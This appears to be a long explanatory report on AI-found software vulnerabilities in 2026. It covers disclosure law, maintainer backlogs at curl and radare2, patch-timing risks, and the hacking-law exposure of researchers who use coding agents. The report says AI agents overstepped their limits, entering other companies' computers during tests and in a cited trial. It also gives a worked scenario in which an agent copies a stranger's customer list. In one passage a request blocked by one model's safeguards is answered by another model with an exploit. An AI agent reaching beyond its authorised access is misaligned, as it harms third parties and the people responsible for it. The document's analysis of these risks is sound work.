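These policies are voluntary, and software makers used to be largely free to decide which authorities to tell about a flaw. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a reporting duty on companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. The duty also covers products sold before that date. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027.

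The duty applies when the maker learns that a flaw is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A report from Big Sleep or Claude about a flaw that nobody has attacked does not trigger the duty. Severe incidents that affect the product's security trigger a similar duty.

The maker has 24 hours from learning of the attacks to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification with general information about the flaw and any protective measures. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. All three go through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national computer emergency team, normally in the country where the maker has its main EU establishment. The national team usually passes the information to its counterparts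 in other countries where the product is sold. The maker must also inform affected users.

In the Calder Freight example, suppose the delivery software's maker learns at 10:00 on 20 February that criminals are using the flaw. The maker's early warning is due by 10:00 on 21 February and its notification by 10:00 on 23 February. Under the seven-day rules of Project Zero and Anthropic, publication would follow around 27 February. If the maker releases a patch that day, its final report is due by 13 March.

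A company that breaks this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The duty does not apply to volunteers who do not sell their software. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter obligations and face no fines.

While the Act was under negotiation, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter of October 2023 that governments would gain a running list of software with unfixed flaws. They warned that someone could steal the list and that intelligence services could use it for spying. The final text meets part of the objection. A national team can delay passing on a sensitive report, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first receives only general information. The early notifications do not have to include a working exploit. But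 OpenAI warned after the PHP case that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability, and an AI model makes it easier to find the faulty code from a general description.

The list contains only flaws that at least one attacker already uses, so a thief would mostly learn about flaws that another criminal already knows. Thieves may be more interested in the records kept by those who find the flaws. Anthropic alone has reported more than 4,000 findings that, to its knowledge, nobody has patched. Some are false alarms, but the real ones include flaws that no attacker has discovered yet.

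## Can maintainers keep up with the flaws that AI finds?

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In the seven months after its launch, Anthropic's models produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and maintainers fixed a few hundred of them. Anthropic publishes the totals on a dashboard and lists each finding it has reported or plans to report in a ledger. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026) and concluded that it looked like "a staggering failure".

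### What the ledger shows

On 2 November, 7,349 of the findings (19.4%) had a ledger entry. VulnCheck calls these public, but most entries contain little more than a hash and a severity rating, because Anthropic reveals the project's name and the type of flaw only after the disclosure deadline. The ledger marked 217 findings as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) states that Anthropic had reported 4,866 of the rest to maintainers and had yet to report the other 193.

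Garrity had made a similar count in September. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's dashboard and the others from VulnCheck's counts.

| | September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |
| Marked duplicate | 2 | 1,654 | +1,652 |
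| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

Anthropic added 788 findings for every new fix according to its ledger, and 57 according to its dashboard. Anthropic does not explain why the two records differ, but the ledger seems less complete. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic in its own search of CVE records, security advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. Maintainers usually publish a CVE and its patch together, though a CVE does not prove that a patch exists. Even the dashboard leaves out any fix that Anthropic has not noticed, and neither record shows whether users such as Calder Freight have installed the fixes.

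The fix rate also depends on the denominator. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings, but maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or 12% of those reported. That share was up from 6% in May, when the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, as quoted on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026).

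The backlog still grew between 22 May and 2 November, as the totals rose by about 149 reports and 23 patches a week. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to get through the 4,458 remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those reports are mistaken or describe bugs that maintainers will reasonably leave unfixed, so the real backlog is smaller by an unknown amount.

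### Duplicates, withdrawals and attacks

Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings. It uses "withdrawn" for flaws that others already knew about, and for entries whose details someone has edited, because the edited version gets a new hash. These definitions do not support Garrity's reading of the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws before Anthropic disclosed them. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore weak evidence of rediscovery, although Anthropic separately reports that rediscovery is increasing.

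Duplicates took up maintainers' time. Poireault reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. The dashboard for 2 November shows 3,225, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If the two figures cover the same reports, roughly a third of those the maintainers received were duplicates or withdrawn findings.

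VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's "true positive rate", the share of reviewed findings that outside security firms confirmed as real, because it rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates accumulated. The definition explains this too, because Anthropic counts duplicates as real, along with bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the model found something wrong in the code. Maintainers want to know whether a finding needs fixing, which the rate doesn't measure.

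Only two of the 442 CVEs are known to have been used in real attacks, which VulnCheck takes as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about danger. It is fair evidence that attackers have made little use of the flaws published so far, but flaws are normally published after they are patched. Anthropic is worried about the unpatched ones, and attacks that use those might go unnoticed.

Anthropic's main defence is that people, not models, are the bottleneck. By October, it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic also warns that patches lag behind reports because they take a long time to write, and says some maintainers asked it in the spring to send reports more slowly. The criticism that has held up best is Bruce Schneier's from June. In *Anthropic’s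 Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has still published nothing about four-fifths of the individual findings, and little more than a hash for most of the rest.

### Firefox and radare2

Some projects have kept up. Firefox 150, released on 21 April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), this took more than 100 developers roughly two months. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pays its developers and controls its own release schedule. Even so, they averaged fewer than three fixes each, though they presumably had other work.

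Radare2, a free program for analysing other software, has more than a million lines of code, and a hobbyist known as pancake maintains it almost alone. In October pancake enrolled it in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, and two weeks later received 372 reports at one in the morning, each with a way to reproduce the problem. Pancake tested the reports and found no false positives, even after fixing every bug that OpenAI's tools had found earlier in the year.

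The project's rules require any known vulnerability to be fixed and published within 24 hours, which one person could not do for 372 reports. NowSecure, pancake's employer, agreed to free up a couple of weeks for the work. With three coding agents, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. Searching for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code then expanded the 372 reports to roughly 1,500 findings, some duplicates and some requiring a broader redesign. Writing the advisories was also a large task, and pancake built a program to manage it.

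This is the most encouraging case for AI-assisted repair, but it depended on an employer that donated the time and a maintainer who knew the code and was comfortable directing several agents. A volunteer with a job in another field would have received the same email, but their employer would probably not have donated the time to act on it.

### curl, before and after the bounty

curl transfers data over the internet and is built into billions of devices and programs. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented the effects of AI-written reports for longer than almost any other maintainer.

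Early AI-generated vulnerability reports were often worthless. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of talk slides (Stenberg, 2026), analyzes one that described a crash in a function that did not exist. curl paid a bounty for genuine vulnerabilities, so a person who understood nothing about the code could submit a model's answer and hope for money. Checking the claim took the curl team far more effort than making it had taken the sender.

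LWN, a Linux news site, describes several defences that Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four honest answers. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 the team received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and Stenberg announced the end of the bounty to remove the incentive. His slides date both the end of the bounty and curl's departure from HackerOne, the bounty platform, to 1 February.

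The worthless reports had practically disappeared by spring. The bounty had ended, but the models were also improving quickly in the same months, and curl's experience doesn't show how much each contributed. The workload did not shrink. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports in the last few months, all involving AI, and that most were accurate. Accurate reports take longer to deal with than obviously false ones. Stenberg estimates that assessing each one takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick.

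OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November. VulnCheck, writing while the team was still assessing them, reported that curl had rejected 19 of 34 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. The final verdicts are in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
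| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Yet 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, so the rejections were not simply false alarms. The rejections also don't directly test Anthropic's 94.2% rate, because OSS Scanner skips the outside review on which that rate is based. The model was good at finding errors but poor at judging whether an attacker could benefit from them. Stenberg adds that human reporters are bad at that judgment too, and that curl has recently raised its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

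The difference between curl and radare2 may partly come from how they judged the bugs. For radare2, pancake asked whether each bug was real, while curl's team also asked whether it mattered for security. Few curl users had run into the problems the scanner found. Stenberg was glad to have the bugs reported but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

### The load on everyone else

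Few projects describe their experience as openly as curl, but the count of CVEs covers far more software. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report in The Register that the number published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found.

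A doubling of CVEs does not mean software became twice as dangerous, because most of these flaws presumably existed before anyone looked for them, and some CVE numbers go to bugs that curl's team would call ordinary. VulnCheck's 442 CVEs are only about 0.5% of the year's total, so Glasswing by itself explains very little of the increase. Other companies' models, independent researchers and changes in how readily people request a CVE number all contribute. Calder Freight's IT manager still has to check each entry that matches the company's software, whoever found it.

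The pressure on maintainers may be easing in places. Hendrix and Faler cite a November report that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. But Linux has many experienced developers and was among the first targets of these tools, so the peak could still be ahead for smaller projects.

### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

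In mid-November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed around the world and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for hours. Customers of several large banks could not reach their accounts, Apple's online services faltered, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Many commentators blamed the rush to patch flaws found by AI.

Rushed patches could plausibly cause outages, because a patch changes working software and a team in a hurry tests it less. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes reports that banks and the NSA made this connection. Senator Mark Warner made it publicly, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026).

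But the official explanations were more ordinary. They included a network upgrade, a router and a software release, according to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026), though Kuo believes the patching theory. The research chief at Downdetector, a service that collects users' complaints about outages, told Gioino that the cluster was partly coincidence and that outages were trending downward. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or the work of attackers. The patching theory could still be true, since several organisations could each have broken their own systems while hurrying for the same reason.

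For now the link is a reasonable suspicion. An outage attributed to a "network upgrade" may or may not have come from a rushed fix for a flaw that AI found. To confirm the link for any one outage, an investigator would have to identify the change that caused the failure and show that it fixed a security flaw, that AI had found the flaw, and that the organisation had cut its testing short.

### Ten minutes after a public fix

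An organisation that takes time to test a patch properly also gives attackers more time, and they may need very little. Anil Madhavapeddy is a maintainer of cohttp, a library for building web servers in the OCaml programming language. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw, found with Claude Fable, that could expose files a server was not supposed to share. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes the days that followed.

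Madhavapeddy first asked Fable to look for related problems, but its safeguards blocked the request. A DeepSeek model found several and, given only a rough idea of where to look, produced a working exploit in under a minute. After discussing possible fixes with the reporter, Madhavapeddy posted one publicly so that other developers could review it, expecting to release it within a week or two. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that matched the flaw.

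The case is alarming, but it comes from the logs of one website. Automated scanners try this old type of attack on many servers, so some of the requests might have arrived anyway. Comparing them with requests from the days before the fix would show how unusual they were. The test with DeepSeek is better evidence against embargoes, because it shows that an attacker could have found the flaw from a hint, before any fix was visible.

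Madhavapeddy cites an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions, but only one when it did not. The sample was tiny and the model is now obsolete, but the gap shows how much a description can help an attacker. More recently, attackers targeted a flaw in the programming tool marimo nine hours after its advisory appeared, and one in the AI tool Langflow after 20 hours.

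Mandiant's average time from patch to first exploitation has also fallen, from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven, meaning that attackers on average first exploited a flaw a week before its patch. The average includes only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few zero-days used for months can lower it a lot, so it does not describe the typical flaw in curl or radare2. It does suggest that attackers often already know about the flaws they want most while those flaws are under embargo.

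### Where a maintainer's hours go

A project keeps up only if its maintainers can process reports as fast as they arrive:

reports handled per week = hours available / (hours to assess a report + share needing a fix × hours per fix)

Suppose that a volunteer maintains the software behind Calder Freight's delivery website and has ten hours a week for security. Each report takes three hours to assess, and half of them also need a two-hour fix. If ten reports arrive every week, the backlog grows by more than seven reports a week. The table compares some possible remedies, again with invented numbers.

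| Change | Reports handled per week |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Supplied patches halve the time per fix | 2.9 |
| Better-checked reports cut assessment to one hour | 5 |
| Funding doubles the hours | 5 |
| Better-checked reports and doubled hours | 10 |

**AI-written patches** help least here because assessment takes most of the time, as it does at curl. Many also need more work. A few of the patches that OSS Scanner sent to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the long report and write the fix. pancake found that the patches for radare2 often treated a symptom, overlooked a design decision or left the same mistake in nearby code. Agents were much more useful when pancake directed them and reviewed what they wrote. The evidence therefore favours giving maintainers good tools over sending them finished patches. Anthropic offers eligible open-source maintainers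 six months of its Claude Ultra subscription free.

**Paid maintainers** have kept up most consistently, since both Firefox and radare2 relied on salaried time. Companies that own their code can assign people to it. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though the figure doesn't measure how serious they were. Anthropic's $35 million in credits will support patching in widely used open-source projects (The Next Web, 2026), but credits pay for a model's work and don't supply the human hours that maintainers lack.

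**Fewer and better-checked reports** have worked well at curl. Over about a year, the security company Aisle used its own AI tools to find flaws in curl that led to 35 CVEs, more than any other group or person. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits detailed, accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans", who also contributed several dozen changes to the code. OSS Scanner's 45 reports yielded five vulnerabilities. The comparison is uneven because Aisle had a year and searched the code first, but Aisle also did much of the work that Anthropic's service leaves to the maintainer.

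Anthropic acknowledges this division of labour on its *OSS Scanner* page, which describes the service as a fast track for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. An overwhelmed project can stay out, and pancake, who chose to join, thought the arrangement was fair.

**Faster releases** shorten the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. Google now sends small updates directly to users of its Chrome browser, sometimes before it changes the public code. Madhavapeddy points out that the maintainers of a library cannot do this, because they do not control the programs that include it. The company behind Calder Freight's website would have to adopt a new version of cohttp, test it and ship its own update. If hurried patching did contribute to the November outages, an organisation would need automated tests and a quick way to undo a bad update before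 it could safely patch faster.

**Private fixing** would have kept the cohttp patch out of sight until release, but it would also have excluded the outside reviewers for whom Madhavapeddy posted the fix. It protects users only until attackers can study the released patch. The curl project now discusses minor flaws in public from the start so that more people can help, and it posted all 45 OSS Scanner reports openly. Secrecy is worthwhile for a flaw that could give an intruder control of a server, but for dozens of trivial flaws it mainly keeps volunteers away.

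The table does not show that checking reports more carefully can leave real flaws unreported. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs that nobody will fix, but Anthropic says that many are real and that it has not had the capacity to report them. Their maintainers are spared the extra work, but they cannot fix flaws they have not heard of, and another model may find those flaws first.

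## What legal risks does a security researcher who uses AI run?

Independent researchers could find some of those flaws before attackers do. They run little risk under hacking law when they examine a program on their own computers, but testing a company's live server may be a crime, and a coding agent makes it easier to do this by accident.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It originally protected government and financial computers, but Congress widened it in 1996, and it now covers practically every machine on the internet.

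The provision that matters most to researchers applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or exceeds their authorised access, and obtains information by doing so. At Calder Freight, a stranger who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorisation. The clerk, who is allowed to read invoices, would exceed authorised access by breaking into the payroll folder. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for financial gain.

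Until 2021, courts disagreed about whether people violate the CFAA when they look up information they are allowed to access, but for a forbidden reason. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, which his department's rules prohibited. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to obtain that information from the database. The vote was 6 to 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett's majority opinion, which calls the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system.

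The decision helped researchers, since misusing information they are entitled to obtain is no longer a federal hacking crime. But the Court left open whether a gate must be technical or can also be a contract term. A password is the clearest gate, and Lawfare points to a footnote suggesting that the test might depend on authentication. A ban on automated scanning in a website's terms is a harder case. The digital-rights group EFF reads the opinion as making it difficult for a company to turn conduct into a crime by cleverly drafting its terms. I think that is the better reading, but a researcher whose agent ignores such a ban is relying on a point the Court did not decide.

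A company can also sue under the CFAA if the violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year. If its staff cost $100 an hour, 50 hours of investigation would be enough. In Amazon's lawsuit over AI company Perplexity's shopping agent, the trial judge counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent on tools to detect and block the agent toward that minimum. The appeals court lifted the resulting injunction for a different reason, and Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) does not decide which costs count as a loss.

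### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy is in *9-48.000*, a section of the department's handbook for prosecutors, and has three conditions. The researcher must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harming anyone. The results must serve mainly to make that kind of product or service, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it does not qualify.

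The policy does not mention AI, so a researcher who uses an agent has to meet the same conditions as one who works by hand. An agent makes it harder to meet the second condition, that the work be designed to avoid harm. A researcher who leaves an agent running overnight with access to the whole internet would have trouble showing this, even with the same honest motive as one who confines the agent to a single server and watches it work.

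Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. They will not bring a case merely because someone broke a public website's terms of service. But they will treat any further access as unauthorised once the system's owner has clearly withdrawn permission in writing and the user has received and understood the message.

The policy still appears to be in force. It was unchanged in the handbook in May 2026, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted it as current in October.

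The Justice Department's charging policy gives researchers only limited protection, because it is guidance for the department's own lawyers and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It also leaves state prosecutors and private companies free to act, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. California, for example, has its own law against knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing it "to be accessed", and victims can sue under that law.

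### Copyright law and digital locks

Researchers can also break the law by examining a product they own. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright covers software, so a researcher who defeats the encryption on their own home router to study its program could violate section 1201.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The October 2024 round renewed the exemption for good-faith security research. It covers devices the researcher acquired lawfully, and other systems if the owner or operator has authorised the work. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the Copyright Office's recommendation in the previous round. The exemption does not protect a researcher from the CFAA or other laws, or allow anyone to distribute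 tools for breaking digital locks.

In the same round, researchers asked for a new exemption to study bias and other harmful output in generative AI systems, work that can involve bypassing a model's safeguards. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The Office concluded that the obstacles the researchers described came mostly from sources other than section 1201, such as providers' terms of service and the threat of losing an account, and that an exemption could not remove those obstacles.

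The refusal matters less to someone who uses AI to find security flaws than to someone who studies the AI itself. A researcher whose agent looks for flaws in a router can use the renewed exemption, and a researcher looking for a security flaw in an AI program should be able to use it on the same conditions. Someone who persuades a chatbot to produce biased answers has no exemption, but may not need one if typing a cleverly worded prompt does not count as circumvention. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

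### Britain and the rest of Europe

In Britain, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if the motive is good. It is also an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for an intrusion, which is a concern for researchers who publish exploits.

Researchers have campaigned for years for a defence in the Act. The government promised one in its National Cyber Action Plan, launched on 9 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). Most of the plan depends on a bill that the government has not yet published, so researchers do not know what conditions they would have to meet and cannot yet rely on the defence.

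Germany is in a similar position. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), a white paper from the German Informatics Society, lists provisions of the criminal code, the trade secrets act and the copyright act that can affect people who look for security flaws. A 2024 justice ministry draft would have exempted well-meaning researchers from parts of the criminal code, but it never became law.

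Other European countries already offer protection:

| Country | Protection for good-faith researchers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None yet; the government has promised a defence | Unknown |
| Germany | No specific exemption | – |
| Netherlands | Prosecutors' policy | Public interest, no more intrusion than necessary, no milder method available |
| Belgium | Statute, since 2023 | No intent to harm, no more intrusion than necessary, prompt reports to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, no publication without the centre's consent |
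| Portugal | Statute, since December 2025 | Prompt reports, no profit beyond normal pay, no phishing or password theft, deletion of any data soon after the fix |

The Belgian and Portuguese statutes give a researcher protection they can rely on in court, whereas the Dutch and American policies guide prosecutors. But a researcher can easily lose the statutory protection by mistake. A coding agent may collect passwords as a routine step in a test, and in Portugal its user could lose the exemption as a result. Each statute also applies only to charges in its own country, so a Belgian researcher whose agent enters a server in Germany can still be charged there.

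### Permission from the target and from the model's provider

The safest course is to get permission first. Many companies publish a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or report researchers who stay within stated limits, as part of a bug bounty or disclosure programme. It typically lists the systems researchers may test and the methods they may use, and states that the company considers such testing authorised. That statement protects researchers better than a promise of lenient treatment, because someone with valid authorisation has not accessed the computer "without authorization".

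A company can give this permission only for systems it controls. Calder Freight can let researchers test its delivery software, but not its hosting provider's network. Calder Freight may also forbid automated scanning, so a researcher should check the rules before starting an agent and not assume that the agent will follow them.

Older safe harbours mostly concern conventional software flaws, and someone who makes a chatbot give dangerous advice may not have found such a flaw. In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne introduced a framework for good-faith AI research that also covers safety problems and other unexpected behaviour (Johnson, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, so researchers still have to check whether a company has adopted it.

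*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten American state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for research done with AI. The bills regulate developers, not researchers. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Developers might respond by blocking more security work, including legitimate research.

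A researcher also needs to follow the rules of the company whose model they use. Calder Freight's permission does not bind Anthropic or OpenAI, and either company may close an account over work that the target's owner approved. Verified access makes a mistaken ban less likely but does not authorise anyone to test a third party's system.

For a researcher with honest motives, losing the account is probably a greater risk than going to prison. The provider can close the account without a hearing, which may interrupt paid work and cut off access to the record of what the agent did. The provider could also sue for breach of contract. Under the 2022 policy, breaching the provider's terms would not by itself lead to a federal hacking charge. But a researcher who opens another account after a clear written ban is in a weaker position, because the provider has expressly withdrawn permission.

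### An agent enters the wrong machine

Suppose Calder Freight hires a self-employed tester in California to examine its delivery server and signs a document naming only that server. The tester gives the job to a coding agent. On the server, the agent finds a password for a mapping company's computer, logs in to that computer and copies a customer list. The tester notices 40 minutes later, stops the agent and calls the mapping company. Its staff spend 60 hours, at $100 an hour, checking what happened.

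This kind of accident is common enough that testers should plan for it. It happened to most of the testers who used an agent in the trial by Yu and colleagues. During Anthropic's own tests, its models entered the systems of three companies. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the instructions in some of those tests described the model's environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had left the model connected to real systems.

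#### Who accessed the mapping company's computer?

The Amazon case offers the best guidance so far. It was the first federal appeals decision on AI agents and the CFAA, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity's agent ran in a browser on the customer's computer, sent screenshots to Perplexity and received instructions back. Amazon argued that Perplexity was therefore accessing its computers. Judge Smith disagreed, reasoning that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. In the judge's view, the agent was only a tool, and the customer using it had accessed Amazon's computers.

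By that reasoning, the tester is more likely than the model's provider to have accessed the mapping company's computer. But the comparison is imperfect, because Perplexity's customers sent the agent to Amazon, while the tester sent an agent to a different machine and did not know that the mapping company's computer existed. The court was also deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it limited its ruling to the facts before it. It left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself accessed the computer. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, so the ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). No appeals court has decided who accesses a computer that an agent chose for itself.

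#### Did the tester intend it?

Even if the tester did access the computer, they violated the CFAA only if they did so intentionally. Lawyers who discussed the AI companies' own accidents in 2026 mostly thought this requirement would prevent criminal charges. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under current law. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) also cites legal experts who expected prosecutors to face an extremely high burden. The tester could make the same defence with better evidence, because the signed document shows which machine the agent was supposed to test.

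Some people compare such accidents with the Morris worm of 1988, which spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. Robert Morris, who wrote it, had not meant to do so much damage, but a jury convicted him under the CFAA. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but did not have to prove he intended the damage. The ruling helps our tester, because Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the tester wanted the agent to stay on one.

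Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who also spoke to Johnson, argues that ignorance is a good excuse only the first time, because after several incidents an AI company knows what its agents can do. The same could be said of a tester whose agent has strayed before, or who has read about the trial by Yu and colleagues. Such knowledge is a good argument that the tester was careless or even reckless, but it is less convincing as proof of intent, since someone can know that an agent might stray without wanting it to enter a particular company's computer.

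Small changes to the facts could matter a great deal:

| What the tester did | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Blocked the agent's access to all other machines, but the block failed | Good evidence that the entry was accidental |
| Told the agent to stay on the server, but set no technical limit | Probably still an accident, but a careless one |
| Told the agent to use any password it found, anywhere | A prosecutor could argue that the tester intended whatever access followed |
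| Saw the entry and let the agent continue | The tester knew about the access from then on |

The case is harder if the agent wrote in its log that the second computer seemed to belong to another company, and the tester could have read this at the time but was away. No appeals court has decided whether an agent's output can show what its user knew. If the tester deliberately avoided looking at the log, a prosecutor might call that wilful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge.

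*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to change the law. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Depending on how Congress defines an operator, the bill might apply to a self-employed tester as well as to OpenAI.

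#### Claims outside federal criminal law

The mapping company spent $6,000 on its investigation, so it could probably meet the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, but it would still have to prove intentional access. California's law also covers causing a computer to be accessed. That seems to fit a person who starts an agent, though the person must have acted knowingly. Judge Smith accepted that California's definition of access might be broader than the federal one but reached the same result under both laws.

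To win a negligence claim, the mapping company would have to show that the tester failed to take reasonable care and caused it a loss, but it would not have to prove intent. The Amazon ruling does not address such claims. A negligence claim may be the most likely way for a careful tester to end up in court, which is a good reason to have insurance and a contract that settles who pays for accidents.

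In Britain, a prosecutor would have to prove that the tester knew the access was unauthorised, which would be difficult on these facts. The Belgian and Portuguese protections might not apply, because copying a stranger's customer list was not necessary for testing Calder Freight's server. The tester's prompt phone call would count in their favour everywhere, but Belgium and Portugal also require a report to the authorities.

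#### The records to keep

The tester's best evidence would be the signed permission, the exact instructions to the agent, the network limits and a complete, timestamped log. The log should show when the agent entered the second machine, when the tester noticed and how quickly they stopped the agent. The tester should keep their own copy of the log, since the provider may not keep one.

A testing firm would need much the same records. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, but that the company should be able to explain what its AI was authorised to do and how managers learn of incidents. Telling an agent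 to "follow the law" is not enough by itself to show that a company's controls worked.

The log can also create a problem, because it may contain the mapping company's customer list. The tester needs to keep proof of what the agent did without keeping the data it took. The tester could agree in writing with the mapping company to keep the log's record of times and actions and delete the customers' details.

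## What does the law require of model providers, and when are they liable?

Suppose the criminals use a commercial model to break into Calder Freight, and the provider notices. One set of laws determines whether the provider must report the break-in, another whether it may read the criminals' messages and show them to the police, and a third whether it owes Calder Freight any money.

### Which incidents a provider must report

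California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every covered company must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

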